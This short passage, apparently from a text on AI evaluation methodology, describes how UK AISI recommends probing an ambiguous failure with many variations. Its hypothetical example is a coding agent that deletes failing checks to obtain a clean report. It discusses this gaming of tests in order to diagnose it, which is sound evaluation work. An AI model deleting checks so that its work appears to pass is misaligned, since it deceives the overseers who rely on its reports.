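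UK AISI suggests following up an ambiguous failure with many variations of the same case. It wants tests that identify "pervasive, coherent and directed misbehaviour", which a single failure cannot establish. If the coding agent deletes failing checks under many ordinary wordings, the behaviour is at least pervasive. To show that it is also directed, the tester would have to vary the situation, for instance by removing any advantage the agent gets from a clean report and checking whether the deletions stop.
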